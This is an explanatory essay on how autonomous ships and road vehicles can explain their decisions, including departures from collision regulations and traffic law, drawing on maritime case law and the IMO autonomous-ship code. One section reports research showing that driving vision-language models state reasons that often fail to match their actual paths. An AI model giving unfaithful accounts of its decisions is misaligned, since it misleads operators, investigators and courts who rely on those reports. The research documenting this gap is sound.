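# Explaining the decisions of autonomous ships and road vehicles, including departures from the rules to avoid a hazard

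## Who asks an autonomous ship or car for its reasons, and when

An autonomous ship is a ship that can, to varying degrees, operate without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Both have to follow rules written for human crews and drivers. For ships, these are chiefly the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. For road vehicles, they are the traffic laws of each country.

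Usually the rule is clear and the autonomous ship or car follows it. But the COLREGs require a "safe speed" without specifying a number, and sometimes following a rule would lead to the harm it was meant to prevent. Other people then want to know why the ship or car acted as it did. They may be passengers, or they may have to approve the manoeuvre or decide who pays for the damage. A ship's officer or a driver can explain their reasons in words, but people can learn a navigation system's reasons only if its designers kept them in a form that someone can retrieve.

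### Two cases

Two motor vessels are crossing in open water. The give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel, which is autonomous, must at first hold its course and speed. The autonomous vessel's radar shows the other ship approaching without turning or slowing, and the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two will reach if both continue as predicted, stays near zero. The COLREGs let the stand-on vessel act at some point and eventually require it to, but they set no distance or time. If it turns early, the other ship may turn at the same moment and undo the manoeuvre, but if it waits, its own turn may no longer be enough. It is also unclear why the other ship has not acted. Its officer may seem inattentive but lack the room to turn. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) uses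 70 simulated traffic situations, including one in which the crossing ship that should give way has little room to do so.

An autonomous car may come up behind a stalled vehicle or a slow cyclist where a solid line divides the two directions of traffic and the lane is too narrow for passing. The car can wait or cross the line.

Ships and cars differ in how much time they have to act. Two ships that each make 15 knots on courses at right angles, three nautical miles apart, have about eight and a half minutes before they meet. The car can wait behind the stalled vehicle for as long as its passengers will tolerate, but once it pulls out it has seconds. A car overtaking a cyclist at 40 km/h, when the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h and the car must gain 30 metres, spends a little over four seconds in the opposite lane. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 60 metres in that time. A car that has misjudged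 the gap can still brake hard. A large ship responds slowly to its rudder and needs a long distance to stop, so its turn works only if it starts well before the danger looks acute.

The ships can communicate by radio, and most broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the automatic identification system (AIS). The car can signal with its indicators, lights and horn, but it cannot send the oncoming driver a question.

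Who is in charge also varies. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes the IMO's four degrees of autonomy, which run from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one. People usually monitor even a fully autonomous ship from a remote operations centre, where they can operate some or all of its functions. On the road, the nearest equivalent is the driver in a supervised car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised systems in which the car drives the whole route. The driver remains responsible and must be ready to take control instantly, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no such duty.

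### How the system decides, and where reasons get lost

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical design of an autonomous road vehicle as a sequence of stages. Cameras, radar, laser scanners (LiDAR) and satellite receivers supply raw data. Localisation finds the vehicle's position on a map. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

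Ships follow much the same order with different instruments, each with its own weaknesses. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* that S-band radar works well in bad weather but resolves small targets poorly, cameras lose contrast in fog, and AIS fails when a crew switches it off or sends false data.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) used simulation to run a planner that chooses among manoeuvres. The planner builds each candidate by adding a fixed offset to the autopilot's speed and course, projects the motion of the ship and its neighbours forward, and scores the result. The total cost of candidate τ in situation S is φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), a plain sum of seven terms. One term is for collision risk, one for compliance with the COLREGs and one for transitions between manoeuvres.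 Two penalise deviation from the autopilot's speed and course, and two penalise changes to the speed and course already chosen. The planner follows the candidate with the lowest total for five seconds, then computes again.

This matters for departures, meaning actions that do not follow the rule or procedure that would normally apply. In such a sum, a breach of the COLREGs is one of seven penalties, so the system chooses a manoeuvre that breaches them whenever it reduces the other six by more than the breach adds. The calculation does not mark this choice as an exception, so an engineer can read every number behind it without finding a statement that the departure was allowed or necessary.

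Other reasons are lost earlier in the processing. A tracker may turn a weak, intermittent echo into a firm position and pass it on without the doubt, which is why Liu and colleagues want the choice of manoeuvre to take account of uncertainty from perception and prediction. A stand-on vessel's case for manoeuvring rests entirely on the judgement that the other ship will not act. If the software predicts every nearby ship's movement by extending its present course, that conclusion is a default setting rather than a judgement.

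Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions, make the loss worse. Liu and colleagues call rule-based avoidance relatively transparent, though they add that programmers struggle to turn context-dependent rules into conditions a computer can check. A learned policy has no such conditions. On the road, the shift to learning has gone furthest in end-to-end driving, where one jointly trained model turns sensor data into steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) rightly objects that end-to-end systems can still have structure, since many contain learned representations organised around planning. Engineers may therefore find an intermediate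 representation of the scene to inspect, but they should not expect to find the step at which avoiding the stalled car took priority over staying behind the solid line.

Some newer driving models write out a reason in plain language before they produce a path, but these explanations have so far been unreliable. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for the difference between a stated rationale and what actually determined the motion. It contrasts such models with a rule-based planner, whose internal trace records the active constraints, the candidates, the safety checks and the scores behind the final choice.

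Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far a model's stated reasoning can differ from its driving. The path of one model, Alpamayo-1.5, ended on the side given in its text in only 71 of the 155 scenes where the text specified left or right. For another, AutoVLA, the two matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of driving events, yet its path shifted more when the researchers deleted its text than when they changed the text's meaning. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared 13 models and found no statistical correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it predicted the path. A fluent explanation that the car moved out because of a cyclist is therefore weak evidence that the cyclist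 caused the move.

### Transparency, explanation, justification

Transparency means showing what a system perceives, predicts and intends. Explainability means being able to give the reasons for a decision in a form its audience can use. Jose and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The first layer of a display that van de Merwe and colleagues designed, for example, shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps, and adds "GW" for give-way. A supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard, but not why it will turn instead of slowing down. That would take a contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons a system chose one action over a named alternative.

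The terms "transparency" and "explainability" do not have settled meanings. Van de Merwe and colleagues count the "why" as part of transparency. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) present a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that treats explainability as the part of transparency accessible to non-experts and requires honest information about causes. The draft has since become IEEE Standard 7001-2021, which *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* applies to robots that deal with the public. The narrower usage is more useful for ships and cars, because a display can easily show the intention without the reason.

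A justification gives reasons showing that a departure from the rules was permitted and needed, while a faithful explanation reports what actually determined the decision. Suppose the car crossed the solid line because its camera misidentified the line as broken. That explanation is true and complete, but it does not justify the crossing. Now suppose that waiting was dangerous and the opposite lane was empty, but the car crossed because its planner's penalty for delay had grown large. A lawyer could build a sound justification from the recorded scene, but it would not be a faithful explanation. It would also give no assurance that the car would act safely at the next solid line, where the opposite lane may not be empty.

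*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) borrows a definition of accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met procedural and substantive standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. Checking the decision against those standards requires a justification for it, while finding the person responsible usually requires an account of what caused it.

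### The audiences, sorted by the clock

Omeiza and colleagues made an early attempt to classify the people who want explanations from road vehicles. Class A covers end users and the public, including passengers, "auxiliary drivers" who may share the driving, pedestrians and other road users. Class B covers developers and technicians, and Class C covers auditors, regulators, accident investigators and insurers. The IEEE draft of the same year lists five groups: users; the wider public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. It grades transparency for each group from 0 to 5.

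Neither list has a separate place for the remote operator, and Class A puts a driver who may have to grab the wheel together with a passenger who has no wheel to grab. For departures from a rule, the time at which someone asks separates the needs better. In the two cases the questions look roughly like this:

| Who asks | When | The stand-on ship | The car at the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving regulator | Before approval | At what range and closing speed will it stop holding its course? | When will it cross, and when will it wait? |
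| Operator, navigator or supervising driver | During the event | Why turn now, and why not slow down? | Is the opposite lane clear, or should I take over? |
| Passenger | During the event | Why did the ferry swing round? | Why are we on the wrong side? |
| Nearby ships and road users | During the event | Which way is it turning? | Is it pulling out? |
| Accident investigator | After the event | When did the system first treat the other ship as not acting? | Did it detect the line and the oncoming car? |
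| Court | After the event | Was the turn permitted and needed at that moment? | Was waiting a reasonable alternative? |

*Before approval*, the question concerns a policy, since no event has happened yet. Winfield and colleagues explain that at the lowest level in the IEEE draft, a certifier needs a technical specification and documents showing how the maker checked the system against it. At higher levels, the certifier may need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests and, for learning systems, the composition and origin of the training data. Deciding what the specification should contain is harder. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work on the "semantic gap" that arises when designers lack a thorough specification of the system. The stand-on case has such a gap because the rule gives no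 number and the developer must choose one. The regulator needs to see both that number and the reasons for it.

*During the event*, the main audience for an explanation is the person who can intervene. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the remote operator's work starts with an alarm, after which the system has a fixed time to find a solution. If it proposes one, the operator accepts or overrides it; if not, the operator makes a plan alone. An explanation is most useful when the operator has a proposal to judge, because the operator can accept a bad one or reject a good one. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and being ready to override it when it is wrong. If neither the system nor the operator has noticed the hazard, reasons for a proposal don't help, and only a view of what the sensors have and have not detected might.

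Staffing makes this harder. In one concept from the same review, a single operator monitors up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes of every hour on each. An alarm could then concern a ship the operator last checked fifty minutes earlier, and the operator would have to work out where the surrounding traffic is before judging the proposed turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues propose showing the decision first, then the analysis behind it, and the raw inputs last. Eight minutes may be enough to go through these. A supervising driver does not have that much time once the car has crossed the line, so any explanation meant to help the driver decide whether to veto the move has to arrive while the car is still waiting.

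Passengers usually have no manoeuvre to approve, but an explanation can help them form a working idea of how the machine behaves and match their confidence to it, as Winfield and colleagues say of users in general. People outside the ship or car need to know what it is about to do more than why. An officer on the give-way ship who notices the other vessel late has to know which way it is turning. Zhang and colleagues report proposals for screens on the hull that would signal to nearby ships in text and symbols.

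*After the event*, investigators have time but often no witness. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, illustrates this with the Molly problem, which Omeiza and colleagues retell. A self-driving vehicle with nobody in it hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. The investigator has only what the vehicle recorded. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder essential, and ideally it would record the system's internal decision process as well as outward events. Somebody has to decide what to record long before the accident. A log of only positions and speeds can show that the ship turned late, but not whether the system detected the other vessel late or detected it in time and kept waiting for it to give way.

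Courts and the experts who advise them start from the investigators' findings. Winfield and colleagues expect them also to ask about the maker's quality management, and perhaps for proof of an ethical risk assessment. Two more of the gaps that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe arise at this stage. It may be unclear whether the human or the system caused the accident, and who has to compensate the injured. In the solid-line case, both could depend on the setting for how long the car waits before pulling out, and on whether the maker, the fleet operator or the person in the driver's seat could change it.

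## Collision regulations at sea: good seamanship, safe speed and departing from a rule

The COLREGs are the starting point for deciding whether the autonomous stand-on ship may turn and what its operator has to show afterwards. Canada's *Collision Regulations* reproduce them with the Canadian changes marked. Rule 2, which applies alongside all the other rules, has two paragraphs.

Under Rule 2(a), owners, masters and crews remain answerable for failing to comply with the rules and for failing to take any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case may require. Seafarers call the second duty good seamanship. A ship can obey every other rule and still be at fault, for instance if its crew anchors before a gale with too little chain out.

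Rule 2(b) covers situations in which following a rule would lead into danger. It requires navigators to allow for special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Rule 2 as a whole therefore requires navigators to follow the rules and to do more than the rules specify when necessary, but it also permits them to depart from the rules in some circumstances.

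In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, Briggs and Hamblen (2021), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, rejected reading the two paragraphs together as a general licence for good judgement. They wrote that compliance is itself a first principle of good seamanship. They quoted a judge in a 1949 case who doubted that the first paragraph was more than "a solemn warning" that a crew which complies must still use reasonable skill and care. In their view, the second paragraph justifies only a limited departure, in circumstances that meet "the stern test of necessity to avoid immediate danger".

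Rule 8, on action to avoid collision, now has the same order of priority. The version in the Government of Ireland's *Collision Regulations (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order, 1984* (1984) required only that such action be positive, early and seamanlike where circumstances allowed. The current version first requires it to follow the steering and sailing rules. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should also be large enough for the other ship to notice, and a succession of small changes should be avoided. This is awkward for software such as the planner that Jose and colleagues ran, which recomputes its choice every five seconds. Without its penalties for changing its choice, it could easily produce a string of small turns that nobody on the other ship's bridge could interpret.

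### When a turn is not a departure

The rules permit or require much of what looks like rule-breaking at sea, usually including a turn by the stand-on ship. Rule 17(a)(i) requires that ship to keep its course and speed. Rule 17(a)(ii) allows it to manoeuvre as soon as it "becomes apparent" that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. Rule 17(b) requires it to act once the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. A ship that turns under either provision complies with Rule 17, so its operator does not have to meet the strict test of Rule 2(b).

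The operator still needs reasons, but different ones. For the optional turn, the record must show what made the other ship's inaction apparent, and when. For the compulsory turn, it must include an estimate of what the other ship could still have done. That estimate depends on the other ship's turning circle, which the autonomous ship has to assume because it cannot observe it. Rule 17(c) adds that a ship making the optional turn should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. If the ship turns before the other ship's inaction is apparent, it has broken Rule 17, and only Rule 2(b) can excuse it.

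Even the duty to keep course and speed allows some changes of heading and speed. Briggs and Hamblen rely on older cases in which a stand-on ship counted as keeping its course while following a bend in a river, and as keeping its speed while stopping to pick up a pilot. The duty depends on the manoeuvre the ship was visibly engaged in. A monitoring program that reported every change of heading by a stand-on ship as a departure would therefore be wrong in law, and its false reports would make real departures harder to find.

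Other rules have their own exceptions. For example, Rule 10 normally keeps ships out of the zone between two traffic lanes but lets them enter it in an emergency to avoid immediate danger. Rules 11 to 18 apply only when one ship can be seen by eye from the other. In fog, ships that have detected each other only by radar follow Rule 19 instead, which assigns no stand-on or give-way roles. The log therefore has to show which rules applied before anyone can judge whether a ship departed from them, and a radar track alone is not enough to show this.

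### What a justification has to establish

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship meets a coaster head-on. Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard and makes no exception for circumstances. However, a small boat has capsized close on the cargo ship's starboard bow, leaving people in the water, so the cargo ship keeps its heading and reverses its engines. Rule 8(e) includes stopping as a way to avoid a collision, but the ship has not made the turn required by Rule 14, so its operator must rely on Rule 2(b) to justify the departure.

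The operator first has to identify the danger, in this case people in the water, and state which sensors detected them, at what position and with what confidence. To establish that the danger was immediate, the record should include when the system detected the people and the coaster, and how much time remained. Briggs and Hamblen quote an earlier judge as saying that the rules are meant to keep ships out of situations where crews must decide "without time for proper thought". An operator whose ship ignored the coaster for ten minutes and then ran out of room will struggle to argue that departing from the rules was necessary.

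It is harder to prove that following the rule would not have worked. Briggs and Hamblen cite the textbook *Marsden and Gault on Collisions at Sea*, where the standard, drawn from an 1866 case, is "clear proof" that adherence to the rules would have caused the danger. The ship never made the turn, so the evidence has to be a projection, here the path of a starboard turn at that speed, passing through the people's position. The textbook's wording is slightly narrower than the rule's, because a departure might be "necessary to avoid" a danger that obedience would not have caused but would have failed to remove. The departure for the capsized boat meets either wording, but a prudent designer would keep enough data for the stricter one.

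The projection accounts for the limits of the vessels. The cargo ship's load and speed determine how tightly it can turn, and its draught determines whether it can leave the channel. The projection also includes the coaster's limits, since the rule refers to all the vessels involved.

The operator must then justify choosing this manoeuvre over other ways of breaking the same rule. A turn to port would also have missed the people in the water, but a coaster obeying Rule 14 would turn towards that side, and the two ships would have met there. Because the ship reversed instead, the coaster's turn could still prevent a collision. The departure must also be limited, so the record should show that the ship returned to the ordinary rules once it was clear of the hazard.

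Explaining a departure from a rule therefore requires a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. Here the law fixes the alternative as the action the rule required. To supply this explanation, a planner must store the rule-following candidate as well as the winning manoeuvre, along with the outcome it predicted for that candidate at the time, even if the candidate scored badly.

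Whether a manoeuvre departs from a rule can depend on where it happens. In the US Coast Guard's *Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, Rule 14 for US inland waters opens with the words "Unless otherwise agreed", so two ships that had agreed there on another way to pass would not be departing from the rule.

Rule 2(b) does not require anyone to record the reasons for departing from a rule. Canada's Rule 10(p) does require this for one kind of exception. It lets a ship stay out of a prescribed routing system for compelling reasons, but the crew must enter those reasons in the logbook. For most departures, a master's reasons become known only if something goes wrong and someone asks.

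### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

Jackson, in *The Application of the Collision Regulations* (2022), expects the Supreme Court's judgment to become the leading authority on the COLREGs. It concerns a collision on a clear night in February 2015, just outside the dredged channel to Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. The container ship Ever Smart was leaving along the channel, about 370 metres wide. The tanker Alexandra 1, carrying nearly 114,000 tonnes of condensate, was waiting outside for a pilot, moving forward at one to two and a half knots on a course over the ground that varied between 81 and 127 degrees. For 23 minutes each ship stayed on an almost constant compass bearing from the other, the classic sign that two vessels will collide.

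Both crews made mistakes. Ever Smart drifted to the wrong side of the channel and sped up after its pilot left, although the pilot had warned the master about a vessel to port. Its automatic radar plotting aid was tracking the pilot launch, not Alexandra 1. The master of Alexandra 1 overheard the port controllers telling a tug to pass a mile astern of a waiting tanker. He thought they were talking to Ever Smart, so he did not turn to starboard to line his ship up with the channel. Ever Smart struck Alexandra 1's bow at 12.4 knots.

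If the crossing rules (15 to 17) applied, Alexandra 1 had to keep clear because the other ship was on its starboard side. Rule 9 requires ships in a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side of the channel. The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that Rule 9 displaced the crossing rules because Alexandra 1 was preparing to enter the channel. They added that the crossing rules could not apply to a ship without a sufficiently defined course.

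Briggs and Hamblen disagreed on both points. They held that Rule 9 displaces the crossing rules only once the approaching ship is "shaping to enter", meaning that it is on its final approach and adjusting its course to reach the starboard side of the entrance. A waiting ship does not need to line up its approach in this way, and Alexandra 1 could have stopped or turned to starboard. They also held that the crossing rules do not require either ship to be on a steady course. A change of course can be hard to see at night, but anyone with a compass can check whether a bearing is changing.

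The tanker's owners argued that good seamanship under Rule 2 would fill any gap if the crossing rules did not apply. The judges thought it safer for both crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to improvise without knowing what the other will do. This is a strong argument against software that treats the rules as one consideration among several. If the software departs from a rule, the other crew can no longer rely on that rule to predict what the ship will do, and the planner has to include that risk when it rates the departure's safety.

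Briggs and Hamblen describe the basic test for risk of collision as repeated observation of the other vessel's compass bearing, rather than its closest point of approach (CPA), because the rules must also work for a motorboat without radar. Navigation software usually uses CPA, but an autonomous ship should also log the series of bearings because a court will ask about them.

They also tie the application of the rules to what each crew can reasonably see the other ship doing, so an intention that nobody can observe does not count. If a program switched to the channel rule because a tanker's AIS message gave "Jebel Ali" as its destination, it would repeat the lower courts' mistake, however fluently it explained its reasoning.

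The Supreme Court left the division of blame to the trial judge, who had originally put 80% on Ever Smart. Teare (2022) reconsidered it on the basis that the crossing rules applied. According to EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, he reduced Ever Smart's share only to 70%. Alexandra 1 had failed to give way, but the consequences would have been avoidable without Ever Smart's "gross" failure to keep a look-out.

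### How courts test a navigator's reasons

In August 2020 the ore carrier FMG Sydney and the container ship MSC Apollo collided off Tianjin, China. The judge, Sir Nigel Teare, held MSC Apollo solely liable. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *FMG Sydney collision with MSC Apollo* calls this outcome rare, and rarer still when both ships are under way. MSC Apollo's side had argued that FMG Sydney might have avoided the collision by turning to port at the last moment. According to Clyde & Co's *High Court paves way for 100% apportionment of collision liability* (2023), the judge accepted that this might be true in hindsight, but held that the rules did not allow a port turn at that time. He found that FMG Sydney's turn to starboard was justified in the circumstances as they appeared to its master.

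The rules can forbid a manoeuvre even if it would have worked, and the test of a navigator's reason for acting is what they could know at the time. For an autonomous ship, applying this test depends partly on how the ship stores its data. Tracking software often revises its estimate of where another vessel was as more echoes arrive. If the revised track overwrites the original, the court sees more accurate data than the system had when it acted, and may condemn a reasonable decision or excuse a reckless one.

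Courts also consider whether a fault contributed to the collision. The ships Wilforce and Western Moscow collided in the Singapore Strait after Western Moscow had turned to join the westbound lane without giving the proper signals. EGA Legal's *Wilforce LLC & Anor v Ratu Shipping Co. SA & Anor* reports that the judge counted the missing signals as a breach but not as a cause. He blamed Western Moscow's poor look-out, and he faulted Wilforce for breaking a local rule on readiness to manoeuvre. He could not have drawn that distinction from a log that only listed the rules a ship broke.

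Judges learn much about the reasons for a ship's actions from what people say on the bridge, and an unmanned bridge has no such remarks to record. The voyage data recorders on Ever Smart and Alexandra 1 captured bridge audio as well as positions and orders. The agreed facts quote the tanker master's worry about a "crunch" at the channel entrance. Less than two minutes after the impact, Ever Smart's master asked his crew, "how come you didn't see it?"

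People's own accounts can be wrong too. In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate, and a seaman, Mark Pernia, died. The Independent reported that the captain claimed at his trial that he had known the tanker was ahead but pressed the wrong button when he tried to leave autopilot. The jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. Before jailing him for six years, the judge gave a separate ruling on what had happened during the watch. The Central Criminal Court's *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026) sets out two possibilities, that the captain had kept no proper look-out until about the moment of impact or that he had been paying attention. His culpability depended on which was true, though both accounts end in the same collision.

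### Safe speed as a set of recorded facts

Rule 6 requires a speed at which a ship can take effective action to avoid collision and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. The rule lists six factors for all ships and six more for ships with working radar, and says that they are only "among those" to consider. Each can become something a system records:

| Factor in Rule 6 | What the system would have to record |
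|---|---|
| Visibility | Range at which its cameras last picked out a known object |
| Traffic density, including fishing vessels | Number, spacing and movement of tracked vessels |
| Stopping distance and turning ability | Both values at the present speed and load |
| Background light at night | Parts of the camera image lost to glare |
| Wind, sea, current and nearby hazards | Measurements, and distance to the nearest hazard |
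| Draught and depth of water | Depth under the keel along possible escape paths |
| Limits of the radar and the range scale in use | Settings, blind sectors and known faults |
| Effect of sea and weather on radar | Clutter level, and the echo strength the tracker ignores |
| Small vessels or ice that radar may miss | Smallest object it can count on detecting, and at what range |
| Vessels that radar has detected | Each track, with its uncertainty |
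| Visibility as checked by radar | Radar range at which a target first came into camera view |

Most of these are measurements, but the row on small vessels and ice concerns things the system has not detected. No sensor log can contain them, so the designers have to state an assumption, such as that the radar detects a five-metre wooden boat at one mile, and the ship has to choose its speed accordingly. Radar is the only electronic sensor that Rule 6 names, but a ship that relies on cameras or laser scanners should presumably record their limits in the same way.

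Detection range limits the time a ship has to avoid a collision. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots. If the autonomous ship first detects the other at 3 nautical miles, they meet in six minutes. Three miles is a reasonable figure for a night encounter, since Rule 22 requires the red and green sidelights of a ship of 50 metres or more to be visible at that distance.

The ships close by half a mile every minute. Suppose the tracker takes one minute to settle on the other ship's course, choosing a manoeuvre and getting a remote operator's approval takes another minute, and turning the ship takes a third. The ships are then 1.5 miles apart. If the autonomous ship has turned 60 degrees to starboard and the other ship keeps its course and speed, they close at 22.5 knots along the original line and separate at 13 knots across it. The relative path lies 30 degrees off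 that line, which gives a CPA of 1.5 × sin 30°, or 0.75 miles. Each further minute of delay reduces the CPA by a quarter of a mile, so if the operator takes two minutes longer to approve the turn, the CPA is only a quarter of a mile.

At 15 knots, the ship cannot stop in time. Suppose it takes 1.5 miles and 12 minutes to stop, slowing at a steady rate. If it reverses its engines two minutes after detection, the ships meet only about 24 seconds later than if it had done nothing. At 8 knots, detection at 3 miles leaves nearly eight minutes before the ships would meet, and the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed, falls to 0.43 miles. If the ship again reverses its engines after two minutes, it stops about 50 seconds before the other ship reaches it.

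Real ships do not slow evenly, and lying stopped in another ship's path is hardly safe. But the example shows that an explanation of why fifteen knots was safe must include the detection range, the delays and the stopping distance. Rule 6 does not mention a remote operator's response time, but its list of factors is not exhaustive, and in this example that delay determines how closely the ships pass.

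The judge's findings about Ever Smart confirm that whether a speed is safe depends on more than the number of knots. Visibility was at least ten miles, and 12.4 knots is not fast for a container ship, but he still found the speed excessive and described it as a direct consequence of the failure to keep a good look-out. An autonomous ship whose cameras have failed is in much the same position, and keeping its normal speed would be hard to defend even on a clear night.

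### Can software follow the ordinary practice of seamen?

The IMO's code for autonomous ships keeps them under the COLREGs, so Rule 2(a) has to apply even to a ship with no seamen on board, and arguably it can. The rule covers the owner as well as the master and crew, so somebody remains answerable when the bridge is empty. Its test is whether anyone neglected a precaution, which depends on conduct rather than state of mind. English courts already judge this with the help of nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the judge on seamanship. An assessor could examine an autonomous ship's track and say what a prudent mariner would have done in the same situation.

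One objection to judging software by human seamanship is that assessors' advice can be too imprecise to program in advance. In Ever Smart the trial judge asked what minimum distance, if any, good seamanship required Alexandra 1 to keep from the first pair of channel buoys. The assessors gave no distance. They said that the master could reasonably approach close to his own side of the entrance, "Subject to a good aural and visual lookout". That advice also assumes an officer who listens to the radio and understands what the port is arranging with other ships, which Alexandra 1's master failed to do. Human practice may also be too low a standard for some tasks and too high for others. Software can track fifty vessels without tiring, so the ordinary care of a tired officer would be too low a standard for it, but it may be unable to make sense of an ambiguous radio call.

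The standard therefore looks usable for judging a ship's actions afterwards but weak as a specification of how to act, so developers who encode the rules have to set their own thresholds.

Law reports do not show how early officers usually turn or what speed they consider safe in a given fog. A judgment describes two ships on one occasion, nearly always after something went wrong, and the encounters that navigators resolve safely every day never reach a court. Even disputed collisions rarely reach the highest courts. Before Ever Smart, Britain's highest court had not heard a collision appeal for almost fifty years. The COLREGs refer to ordinary practice without describing it, and assessors give the court their professional opinion of what a prudent mariner should do rather than data on what mariners do. Researchers have to learn about actual practice by asking officers and watching them work.

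## What the international code for autonomous ships and EU law demand

The COLREGs do not require anyone to record why a ship departed from a rule, but newer texts deal with autonomous ships directly. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is the first worldwide safety code for ships whose software may choose the manoeuvre. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It supplements the COLREGs and SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety.

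The Code is not binding. It sets out what ships, companies and operators "should" do, and the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides whether to apply it. It covers only cargo ships, so autonomous passenger ferries fall outside it. Its general principles, including those on oversight, records and software, apply to every ship under the Code. The chapters on particular functions, such as navigation, set goals and "expected performances", which a flag state can agree to waive if the ship's design makes them irrelevant.

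### What the people in charge should be able to do

Under paragraph 8.7 of the IMO text, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should have ample time and enough information to establish situation awareness, which means perceiving the ship's surroundings, understanding them and predicting what comes next. A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene.

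Chapter 14 lets that master work ashore, unless there are people on board. Several masters may be responsible for the ship during one voyage, though only one at a time. The master who must explain a turn may therefore have taken command shortly before it, when the other vessel was already close. To address this, the chapter calls for enough time and suitable procedures at each handover. Remote operators should be at least as qualified as seafarers and have extra training in remote operations.

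Under paragraph 10.7, the software should support these abilities by giving operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, letting them check its output at any time and letting them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. Under paragraph 16.5, the override should also be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

Chapter 13, on alerts, comes closest to describing an on-screen explanation for the operator. An alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. An audible alert should direct the operator to a display that shows at least the alert's cause on request. For example, a dangerous-target alarm should appear at the station that handles collision avoidance. Such an alarm explains why the operator's attention is needed. On the stand-on ship, it could comply with the chapter by reporting that the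 other vessel's CPA is close to zero, without mentioning the turn the software is about to make or why the software is turning rather than slowing down.

### Does any paragraph require reasons for a single manoeuvre?

Paragraph 10.4 of the Code, headed "Transparency and explainability", calls for software that is transparent and explainable throughout its working life and "for all decision-making processes". The stated aim is that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The paragraph mentions auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Without the stated aim, the words "for all decision-making processes" could cover every turn a ship makes. The Code's chapter of definitions does not define transparency or explainability.

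A company could plausibly meet the second sentence with good manuals, a documented training set and a course for its operators, but an operator could not learn from these why the ship made a particular turn. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the second sentence states the purpose of the first. Paragraph 8.7 provides the best argument for the broader reading, because it is hard to verify a decision without knowing the grounds for it. But an experienced officer can verify a proposed turn by looking at the radar and judging independently whether it is safe, and the words "as appropriate" leave open how thorough the check must be.

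Two other paragraphs have promising headings but add little. Paragraph 9.13, "Transparency", is a single sentence about keeping system design transparent for operations and decision-making. Paragraph 10.5, "Accountability", requires that an auditor be able to examine the software and trace it to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. That helps a court determine who is responsible for the software, but not why it acted as it did.

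The record-keeping rules in paragraph 9.10 call for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decision-making where applicable. The company should keep the logs for at least 30 days, protect those stored on board during an incident and give them to the flag state or investigators on request. Paragraph 16.4.2 adds that the navigation system should make its information and "all analysis accessible as necessary". Under paragraph 16.4.3, any action to avoid a collision should be based on an assessment of the risk and of the action needed.

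How useful these paragraphs are depends on the software. For the planner that Jose and colleagues ran, a complete record could include the seven cost terms for every candidate manoeuvre, and an engineer could reconstruct a faithful explanation from them. For an end-to-end neural network, the company might store the sensor data and the exact version of the network, then replay the decision. That record would be complete in a sense, but nobody could tell from it why the network made the decision.

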